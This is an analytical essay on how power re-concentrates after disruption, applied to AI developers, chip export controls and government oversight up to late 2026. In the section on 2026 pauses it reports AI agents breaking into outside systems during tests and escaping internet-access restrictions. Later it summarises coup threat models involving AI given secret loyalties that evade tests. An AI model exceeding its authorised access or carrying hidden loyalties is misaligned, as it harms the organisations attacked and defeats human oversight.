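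The number of groups is more direct evidence of concentration than the level of violence, which can rise whether one group is taking over or ten are fighting to a standstill. Mexico had roughly six large cartels in 2006, and its attorney general counted between 60 and 80 criminal groups at the end of 2012. Many were small, and two organisations, based in Sinaloa and Jalisco, later became much larger than the rest.

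In the 1980s Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo coordinated much of Mexico's drug trade from Guadalajara. After police arrested him in April 1989, his organisation split into regional groups in Tijuana, Juárez and Sinaloa, and no one has controlled the national trade since. The Sinaloa cartel also split, into two warring factions, after its co-founder Ismael Zambada was arrested in July 2024.

### Bitcoin mining

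Computers around the world, rather than a single company, keep Bitcoin's accounts. They compete to add each new block of transactions to a shared record, and the winner receives new bitcoins. This is called mining, and the total computing power used for it is the hashrate. China had most of the hashrate until 2021, when its government banned mining. Cambridge Judge Business School and a later update, *Bitcoin mining* (2022), give estimates of each country's share before and after the ban. Blockworks' *China's Global Bitcoin Hash Power Slips to 0%, Here's Why* reports Cambridge's figures for August 2021.

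| Country | Sept 2019 (%) | April 2021 (%) | Aug 2021 (%) | Jan 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5 | 46.0 | about 0 | 21.1 |
| United States | 4.1 | 16.8 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4 | 8.2 | 18.1 | 13.2 |

China had already lost its dominant share before the ban in June. The American share then rose from 16.8% to 35.4% in four months, but most of that rise would have occurred even if no miners had moved there. If every Chinese machine had stopped and nobody else had added any, America's share would have risen to 16.8 out of the remaining 54, or 31%. This accounts for more than three-quarters of the increase.

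China's near-total disappearance was also partly an illusion. Cambridge estimates location from the internet addresses of miners in a few cooperating pools, and miners who were breaking the law had reason to hide theirs. By January 2022, covert mining had brought China back to second place, and the mining company Luxor still put China's share at about 14% in late 2025. The United States became the largest location, but its share was only half of China's old one, so mining is less concentrated among countries than in 2019.

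The location of mining machines is weak evidence of who controls the network. Most miners join a pool, which combines their computing power and shares the rewards, because a small miner working alone might wait years to win a block. The pool's operator usually chooses which transactions go into each block. A machine in Texas can work for a pool run from China, and its owner can switch to another pool in minutes.

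Control of the pools changed less than the location of mining. In early 2021 the largest pools each had somewhat under a fifth of the hashrate, and Chinese companies ran most of them. In 2025 the American pool Foundry had about 30%, AntPool, which grew out of the Chinese company Bitmain, had somewhat under 20%, and ViaBTC and F2Pool had roughly a tenth each. Mining had spread across more countries, but the leading pool's share had grown. Several smaller pools also appear to copy AntPool's choice of transactions, so these figures may understate how concentrated control is. Bitmain still makes most of the world's mining machines, despite the ban.

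The mining pool GHash.io briefly held about 51% of Bitcoin's hashrate in June 2014, enough to reverse payments or block other people's transactions. Users were alarmed, miners left, and the operator promised to stay below 40%. No later pool has held a majority for long. The miners had an unusually strong reason to leave, since their own bitcoins would have lost value if people stopped trusting the network.

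### Systems designed without a centre

Mastodon is a social network similar to Twitter, but no central company runs it. Anyone can set up a server, and users on one server can follow people on the others. In *Challenges in the Decentralised Web*, Raman and colleagues (2019) measured more than four thousand of these servers and found that the largest 5% had about nine-tenths of the accounts. Three hosting companies carried nearly two-thirds of users, so a failure at one of them could affect people on many servers that appeared to be independent.

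After Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022, many of its users tried Mastodon. About 96% of the migrants tracked in one study settled on the largest quarter of the servers (He et al., 2023). In 2023, Mastodon's official app began to suggest one server, mastodon.social, to new users by default. Newcomers choose a large server partly because they cannot easily judge thousands of small ones, and with a default they don't need to choose.

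But a large server does not control Mastodon the way a company controls its own website. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) explains that each administrator sets the rules for one server and has only limited control over posts from elsewhere. When the far-right network Gab joined, hate speech quickly spread to other servers. Their administrators could block Gab but could not remove it from the whole network. Although users had gathered on a few servers, authority over content remained dispersed. Moderation could still become a reason to centralise. According to the paper, volunteers cannot check so many posts by hand, and an administrator who cannot keep up may turn to an outside service.

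Mark Nottingham, an engineer who works on internet standards, argues in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518, December 2023) that a design can remove central control from one part of a system and let it return in another. Anyone can run a mail server, for example, but spam made filtering expensive, and large providers often distrust mail from servers they do not know. Most people now use a few big providers. Bitcoin has no central record-keeper, but it does have large mining pools and exchanges. This resembles the way profit moves between layers of an industry, although here the pressure comes from tasks such as filtering and building trust.

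Like Christensen's principle, Nottingham's claim is hard to disprove if we can look for a centre anywhere. It is more useful as advice to check the parts a design leaves open. Nottingham thinks standards bodies have limited power to prevent many forms of centralisation. They can still help, for example by making it easier for users to switch.

### Why some networks regain a hub

Ease of movement alone does not produce a new centre. Miners can change pools faster than drug buyers can change markets, yet no pool approaches the share that OMG!OMG! gained within three weeks. The difference is in what people gain by gathering in one place. A market becomes more useful with each person who joins. A miner benefits from joining a pool large enough to pay out regularly, but gains little more if that pool then doubles in size. A pool with a majority would also endanger everyone's coins.

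Ease of movement affects how long a new centre lasts. Because moving was easy, Hydra's users could go to OMG!OMG! almost at once and leave when it stopped working properly. Cartels are at the other extreme, because a trafficking group's strength depends on local gunmen, officials and roads, which a rival has to win town by town. The fall of a leader is therefore more likely to leave several groups that each hold some territory.

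Repeated attacks may also make large markets less attractive. Police and hackers concentrate on the largest ones, and sellers who expect another closure have reason to spread their business. TRM Labs' *Illicit drug sales grew and expanded outside of darknet marketplaces in 2024* reports that Western drug sales are moving to encrypted chat and social media, and that 42% fewer new dark-web markets opened in 2024 than in 2023. Power then disperses among sellers, although they may come to depend on a few chat platforms.

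These explanations fit cases whose outcomes are already known, so the next closure will be a better test. Drughub is now the largest English-language market by listings. If police closed it, total listings would probably recover within months, judging by the record since 2013. If a single market held more than half of all listings a year after the closure, that would be evidence against the idea that repeated raids have made users wary of gathering in one place.

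## What does the pattern predict for AI companies?

Forecasts about AI companies can test the pattern because nobody yet knows how their industry will turn out, just as a forecast written before any police raid on Drughub could. The cases so far suggest three forecasts. First, the lead will pass from company to company, but only a few will ever hold it. Second, if AI models become easy to copy, profit and power will move to another layer of the supply chain, as Christensen's principle implies. Third, if one developer stops work, its rivals will take its customers and its position, much as other dark-web markets did after police raids.

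### The cost of staying in front

Economists expect only a few companies to lead in AI because staying at the front is expensive. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A developer has to pay for computing power, data and skilled staff before it sells anything, but can then serve each additional customer very cheaply. It can also sell the same model to programmers, lawyers and schools, so a large developer spreads its costs over far more sales than a small one.

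The initial cost keeps rising because models improve predictably when developers train them with more computing power. *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (Markus' Academy, 2025), a summary of a talk Korinek gave in November 2024, reports that the effective computing power behind new models was growing tenfold a year.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that staying at the frontier costs each developer $8 billion a year, and that customers together pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to run the models for them. At most three developers can cover their costs. If the cost of staying at the frontier doubles and sales stay the same, only one can. If sales double too, there is still room for three. Rising costs therefore concentrate the market only when they grow faster than sales.

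Korinek and Vipra also found fierce competition among the leading developers. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a wiki summary of their paper, stresses this evidence. Prices resembled those in Bertrand competition, where sellers of nearly identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of one more sale. One newcomer reached the top group within 17 months. But prices that low do not cover the cost of training, so a price war can leave fewer companies in the market. Korinek and Vipra worried that the market might tip towards a single winner, and in an article for INET, an economic research institute, Korinek urged governments to act quickly to prevent that.

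### Who has led since GPT-4

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than fifty standard tests into a single index of how capable AI models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. By June 2026 another 17 models had taken first place, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of lead, including seven in which OpenAI replaced its own model. The lead passed between companies ten times, or eight if we leave out 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a record-breaking model.

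The release dates in Epoch's data also show how long each company was in front between 14 March 2023 and 16 June 2026.

| Company | Models that took the lead | Days in front | Share of days (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | 1,021 | 86 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 124 | 10 |
| Google | 2 | 45 | 4 |

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led the index since March 2023, although Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers have tried, so the leading group did stay small. There is weaker evidence that the lead passes to a new company, because OpenAI regained first place within three months each time Anthropic or Google took it.

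The top model's lead has often been very small. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but the confidence interval for each score was more than ten points wide. Some of the changes in first place may be measurement error. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds tests, so the index can rank two models differently from how people ranked them when they came out.

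Another index ranks the same companies in a different order. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests and compares AI models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 joint first in September 2026. In November, Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take the lead, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models top Epoch's index. She tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

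Seventeen records are too few to show that outsiders cannot break in. If an outsider had a 16% chance of setting each new record, a run of 17 without one would still happen about one time in twenty. But this treats the records as independent, and OpenAI often beat its own previous model with a closely related one. If only the eight changes of company count as separate events, the same would be true of a chance of about 31% each time. A newcomer has also joined the group before. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it first took the lead three years later.

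The forecast would fail if a fourth company led for most of a year, or if several new companies each held the lead in turn. It would also fail if one company stayed as far ahead for several years as OpenAI did for one year with GPT-4. A little over three years is short compared with the ten to twenty years that Microsoft took to succeed IBM and Google took to succeed Microsoft.

### Who earns the money

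Revenue gives a different picture of who leads. Companies often report a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The figures below are unaudited, and some come from unnamed sources.

| Period | OpenAI run rate ($bn) | Anthropic run rate ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about 21 | 9 |
| July and August 2026 | over 40 | 65 |
| Autumn 2026 | about 50 | 81 |

The first two rows come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). OpenAI's last figure comes from *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed in *From Bad To Worse* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). Anthropic's last figure comes from a company filing described in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026).

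PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was nearly three times Anthropic's. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). On these numbers, Anthropic replaced OpenAI as the largest seller in less than a year.

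The two companies count revenue differently, however. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI's recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. The figure later turned out to be about $50 billion, and Freedom Bunker attributes the gap to revenue that belonged to partners. Anthropic has 62% of the two companies' combined run rate if OpenAI's is $50 billion, and 54% if it is $70 billion.

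OpenAI led Epoch's index throughout the first half of 2026, apart from the shared release date in February, yet Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter. A small advantage on tests evidently did not decide where customers spent their money. Anthropic's position does not make it a centre either, and so far the industry has a small leading group but no dominant company. Google, Meta and others also sell AI models, so Anthropic's share of the whole market is lower than its share of the two companies' combined revenue, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can set terms for the industry as Standard Oil once did.

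### How easily rivals can copy a model

Open-weight models give one measure of how easy copying is. Their developers publish the numerical values that make up the model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. If open-weight models match the best closed models soon after the closed ones are released, customers have little reason to pay much more for the closed ones.

Epoch's scores allow a rough estimate of the delay. The next table lists open-weight models that set records for their kind, each alongside the first closed model that had already scored higher.

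| Open-weight model | Released | First closed model above it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1 month |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |

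Copying does not seem to have become easier since early 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 alarmed investors in American AI companies. But the estimates are imprecise. Epoch's confidence interval for GLM-5.2, 149 to 160, is compatible with a delay of about two to ten months. Tests may also miss differences that matter to customers, such as reliability on long tasks.

Prices have fallen most for routine AI work, which is coming to resemble a commodity. PYMNTS reports that Meta's Muse Ember, released in November 2026, costs $0.10 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Baidu, a Chinese company, released a cheap model with published weights at about the same time. The most difficult work does not yet resemble a commodity. Competition at the frontier has been strong, but the best model can still cost more than the one before it. Artificial Analysis calculated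 that GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task, less than half the $7.63 for Fable 5.1 at the same score, but about 60% more than OpenAI's previous model.

### Chips, factories and clouds

The layers beneath the models were already highly concentrated. By Stead and Hobbs's figures, Nvidia's share alone gives AI chips a Herfindahl index of at least 6,900, and TSMC's share contributes 8,100 to the index for advanced chip manufacturing. Cloud computing is less concentrated, since the three largest companies would contribute about 1,500 if their shares were equal. A market of only OpenAI and Anthropic, at their reported run rates, would have an index of about 5,300, and including other developers would probably lower it.

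Nvidia and TSMC were already dominant while models were still hard to copy, so these shares do not confirm the forecast that power will move out of the model layer. One possible test is to track a figure that should change if the forecast is right, such as a developer's revenue for each dollar it spends on computing. Anthropic's was $1.70 in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS. If its model became a commodity, competition should push that figure down towards $1. If chipmakers and cloud companies then earned higher margins, power would have moved to them.

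OpenAI is in a weaker position. Business Today's *OpenAI's revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering* reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter, more than its revenue, compared with an operating loss of $567 million at Anthropic. Both companies have promised to spend far more. PYMNTS puts Anthropic's infrastructure commitments at $518 billion or more, and Freedom Bunker cites an estimate of around $750 billion for OpenAI's computing through the end of the decade. These commitments make the developers dependent on their suppliers, but they also expose the suppliers to two customers that may not be able to pay.

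The forecast is complicated because some companies own businesses in several layers. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an early draft by Korinek and Vipra, says AI developers have growing incentives to combine with suppliers of chips and data and with companies that sell consumer products. Google already designs chips, rents out computing capacity, trains models and uses them in its search engine. Amazon and Alphabet, which owns Google, both have billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. If profit moved from Anthropic's models to the clouds that run them, much of it would go to companies that already own part of Anthropic.

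The obvious candidate for the next layer is advanced chips and the data centres that house them, because developers say they cannot get enough of either. This forecast would fail if open-weight models stayed within two months of the frontier for a whole year and chipmakers and cloud companies had not increased their profit margins two years later.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's leadership crisis may show some of what happens when a developer stops. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join it to lead a new AI group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and brought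 Altman back. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who came.

Other companies moved quickly too. The head of Salesforce, a business software company, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and more than a hundred OpenAI customers reportedly contacted Anthropic over the weekend. OpenAI's board reportedly asked Anthropic about a merger, which Anthropic declined. By 22 November Altman had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

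Sam Altman was back in charge of OpenAI within five days. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the board had de jure power over the company, but the staff and Microsoft had de facto power, because they could rebuild much of it elsewhere. If the employees had been unable to move together, or if Microsoft had lacked the computing capacity for them, the board might have kept Altman out.

This is weak evidence about what happens when a developer stops, because OpenAI's staff stayed at the time and its products kept running. GPT-4 led Epoch's index until the end of February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it by one point. Anthropic had probably started that model before the crisis. Some of OpenAI's senior people left later. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and chief technology officer Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab. Neither company has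 led Epoch's index yet, so the talent spread out more than the technical lead did.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, said at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

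The August pause did not visibly harm OpenAI. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the model tied for first place in Artificial Analysis's index. OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on 1 September, but they must have planned these releases before they knew of the pause.

In September, after an OpenAI agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause. It covered all other training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September but restricted access to it at first.

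OpenAI lost ground in the following two months, but the pause may not have been the cause. Its run rate stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November. Its share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after the launch of GPT-6, then fell to the mid-30s, according to data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Freedom Bunker, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that people familiar with the company attribute the lost ground to the cool reception of GPT-6.2, the model that followed GPT-6.

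The timing could distinguish between these explanations. If OpenAI's share fell during the pause, before customers had tried GPT-6.2, the missing release probably mattered. If it fell only afterwards, the new model's quality is the better explanation, although a pause in training might have affected that quality too. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so their behaviour may overstate how quickly other businesses moved. OpenAI's total revenue did not fall, which suggests that Anthropic gained more from new spending than from taking OpenAI's existing customers.

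The technical lead is just as hard to interpret. Google and then Anthropic led Artificial Analysis's index in November, but GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index. Staff movements are even harder to follow, because companies don't regularly publish how many people leave and where they go.

None of these interruptions took a leading developer out of the market for long. A case would count against the forecast only if a major developer stopped releasing models for at least six months while its customers waited and its rivals gained little. That could happen if the rivals had no spare computing capacity or also slowed down.

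### Stopping together

Coordination could keep a company that stops development from being replaced. If it stops alone, it may lose customers to its rivals, but if they all stop at the same time, none gains at another's expense. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for industry coordination on the pace of AI development in September 2026, and Altman agreed that the companies needed to control the pace. Anthropic also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Under an agreement to stop, each company would gain most by continuing in secret while the others stopped, and these evaluators would help guard against that.

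Biologists did something similar in 1974, when a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, drew up safety rules the following February. But few laboratories could do the work, public agencies paid for most of it, and little money was at stake, whereas AI companies have investors to repay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has suggested that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary, even though Meta delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Competition law may also restrict what rivals can agree to.

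The small number of leaders makes an agreement easier, but the companies just behind them limit how long it could last. On Epoch's scores, xAI released Grok 4.20 about ten weeks after the first model that outscored it, and Meta released Muse Spark about four months after the first model that outscored it. The best open-weight model was about seven months behind in June 2026. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paused, xAI might catch up in about ten weeks and Meta in about four months, assuming both kept up their earlier pace.

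The followers might not keep up their pace if the three leaders stopped, because some of their progress may come from studying the leaders' models and training on their output. If the leaders stopped for six months and the followers slowed down too, an agreement among three companies could be enough for a pause. If the followers overtook them, a pause would need many more members, or control over the chips that all of them use, which would require governments.

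## What does the pattern predict for states as AI advances?

Governments could halt every AI company in their territory at once, because they can pass laws and decide who may buy advanced chips. The United States has used export controls to limit China's access to these chips since October 2022. Those four years provide some evidence on whether limiting one centre of power builds another.

### Export controls and China's chip industry

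American officials wanted the controls to slow China's progress in AI, but the first dominant position to weaken was that of an American company, Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that its share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá*, an article on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, reports that the research firm IDC has since put Nvidia at 34% and Huawei at 28%. When one firm has 95% of a market, the Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, is above 9,000. On IDC's figures it is between about 2,100 and 2,800, depending on how the smaller suppliers divide the remaining 38%.

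Within China, power over AI chips has dispersed in the four years since the first controls. Huawei may now be replacing Nvidia as the centre of power there. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, claims that its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, but nobody has verified this, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report. Nothing comparable has happened in the world market, where Nvidia still had 83% of sales by value in early 2026.

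China's own policies also contributed. It had subsidised its chip industry heavily since 2014, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips. But the controls gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win, because a developer that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to rewrite its software for another maker's. HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors* reports that DeepSeek is training its next main models on Huawei chips, and that Alibaba is training its own on chips it designed itself. Increasing returns then help the Chinese suppliers, since every developer who improves the software for a chip makes that chip more useful to the next developer. Nvidia might therefore fail to regain the Chinese market even if Washington lifted the controls.

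Huawei still cannot replace Nvidia outside China. Xu admits that a single Ascend chip is less powerful than Nvidia's best, and Huawei cannot make enough of them even for China. Chinese manufacturers have to use older lithography machines because they cannot get the most advanced ones, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Restrictions on chips gave Chinese suppliers a protected market, while restrictions on the machines limited what they could produce for it. A government that wanted to hold back a rival without building up the rival's industry would most need to restrict the machines.

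The newest American rule closes a gap in the export controls on AI chips. Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to ship such chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. For comparison, the American company xAI was already using 100,000 H100s in a single data centre in 2024.

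The effect will differ between training models and building applications. A Chinese market researcher quoted by HeadTopics calls the impact on training large models acute, while the founder of an education software company sees little effect on firms that only build applications. HeadTopics also says Chinese developers had rapidly closed the gap with American ones before the rule. But by Epoch's scores, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, went from about one month behind in early 2025 to about seven months behind in mid-2026. A chip shortage would explain a growing delay, but the estimates are too rough to prove it.

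By the end of 2028, it should be clear which of the four outcomes the controls have produced in AI chips. If one Chinese company has more than half of the Chinese market and Nvidia has more than half of the market elsewhere, the outcome is partition. If that Chinese company is also the largest seller abroad, a succession is under way. If Nvidia has regained most of the Chinese market, the outcome is restoration, which would probably require both governments to change policy. President Trump has suggested that the US might let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips in China in two or three years, once newer chips have surpassed them, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If no supplier has half of the Chinese market, power there will have stayed dispersed.

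Partition now looks most likely, partly because China is adding its own restrictions. Lupa.cz reports that Chinese developers will need permission to export large language models and other AI technology.

### Do middle powers gain?

Countries that buy chips should benefit from having two rival suppliers, because they can threaten to switch. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. But Xu said Huawei has no plans to export AI chips on a large scale, and its technology chief for Europe told Lupa.cz that China comes first. Until Huawei has chips to spare, a threat to switch to it is not very convincing.

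The November rule further weakens some middle powers. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but Katten notes that recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report every month. A Malaysian company that wants to build a data centre near Kuala Lumpur has to wait for a licence, while Amazon or Microsoft can import the same chips without one and build nearby. The rule therefore favours American ownership of the cloud layer in these five countries. Their governments keep some power over what happens on their land. Malaysia, for example, plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

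Countries that supply something scarce are better placed, but they have not always been free to use that advantage. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, largely because the United States pressed it not to. The United Arab Emirates has money and energy, and in May 2025 it agreed with Washington on a plan for one of the world's largest AI campuses, much of which American companies are to run. Both countries gained influence over the supply chain but used it within limits that the United States set.

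### Does weakening AI companies strengthen the state?

When one AI company weakens, its rivals may benefit before any government does. A government gains power over companies only if it starts making decisions they used to make, such as when to release a model. By that test, the US government had gained little power over AI developers by the end of 2026.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the whole process. The accord leaves open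 whether these steps should later become law.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it, and the signatories will meet to agree on standards among themselves. The arrangement may even strengthen the signatories if customers come to expect audits that newcomers cannot afford.

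The government has since set deadlines for the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The response to a missed deadline will show more about who holds power than the deadlines do, because if nothing follows, the companies have kept control of their own safety rules.

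New posts have brought AI closer to the centre of government. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes the vice president and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A task force gives officials access and information, but it cannot impose new legal duties on companies by itself. The government needs a new law, or powers under an existing one, to do that.

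Export law is one such power. Seven weeks after Nvidia signed the accord, which was voluntary, the government changed where the company could sell its chips, and the rule was binding within three days. The American state already has a great deal of power over the movement of chips but much less over the training of models. The rule also moved power between departments. The Commerce Department issued it, but Katten reports that Commerce itself said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Bessent had complained about Commerce's delays.

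Talks with China could give Washington a reason to demand more from the companies. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Private companies build those models in both countries, so each government has to learn of incidents from them before it can warn the other. Requiring companies to report incidents would be a natural next step. But a week after the speech, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The dialogue cannot enforce anything, so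 it has not created a centre above the two states.

Companies and the state could also gain power together. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes an imagined scenario in which the American government merges the country's AI projects under a council of officials and executives. The leading company supplies the systems that draft the council's proposals and assess its options, and these systems quietly favour the company. The company therefore shapes what officials know, even though they hold the formal authority. Officials and companies in such an arrangement would have little reason to restrain each other, much as American regulators protected the Bell System for decades.

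Power over models will clearly have moved to the state if, by the end of 2027, an American agency can demand access to an unreleased model and has blocked a release despite the company's objections.

### Soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse

All the centres described so far could break down, because every ruler has needed people who might refuse to cooperate. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the hardliners' coup collapsed. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could end this dependence by doing the work of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup has always required.

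Davidson and his colleagues describe three dangers. A head of state or company could have AI systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. Someone could give the systems a secret loyalty that tests fail to find. A few people could also have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a seizure of power or develop weapons. According to 80,000 Hours, a secret loyalty could spread if disloyal systems help to build the next generation and pass the loyalty on, until armies and ministries use models that all secretly serve the same group. An attacker could also gain power by hacking into many military systems at once and taking them over or disabling them.

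Suppose a coup needs twenty commanders to obey, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all twenty obey is only 12%. If copies of one AI model fill all twenty posts and respond to the order in the same way, they either all obey or all refuse, so the coup's chance of success is 90%. If that model reliably refuses illegal orders, all twenty copies would refuse and the coup would fail. Davidson and his colleagues therefore want developers and governments to train AI systems to obey the law and to let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties.

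Rulers also have limited power because they need workers to carry out their plans. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Governments also depend on taxes from their citizens' work, which gives them a reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would disappear if machines did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes. Elections might continue, but strikes and tax revolts would no longer put pressure on governments.

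One good objection is that an army or police force the plotters do not control may have AI of its own, which would make the coup a contest between similar forces again. Another is that machines need fuel, repairs and electricity, and the people who provide these can stop. A coup that needs no human help at all would therefore probably have to wait for capable robots.

Members of a small ruling group can also turn on each other. If a council of five takes power with AI systems that answer to one of them, the other four are at his mercy. They can foresee this, so they have every reason to insist on shared control or to expose him. The systems also may not follow instructions. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for that reason, and a plotter could not safely rely on a model with the same fault when his life was at risk. But research that makes AI safer for everyone else would weaken this protection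 by also making AI more dependable for him.

Governments could agree to keep people who can refuse orders involved in military decisions. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump's delegation reported that the two leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. How much either promise protects against a coup depends on how many people must be involved. One loyal officer who approves every strike counts as human involvement, but he is much less of a limit than a thousand soldiers who could refuse.

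### Knowledge that no centre could gather

Rulers have also lacked the knowledge to decide everything themselves. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people who often can't put it into words. A planner in the capital doesn't know, as a shopkeeper does, which customers will wait for a late delivery. Decisions therefore work better when the people on the spot make them.

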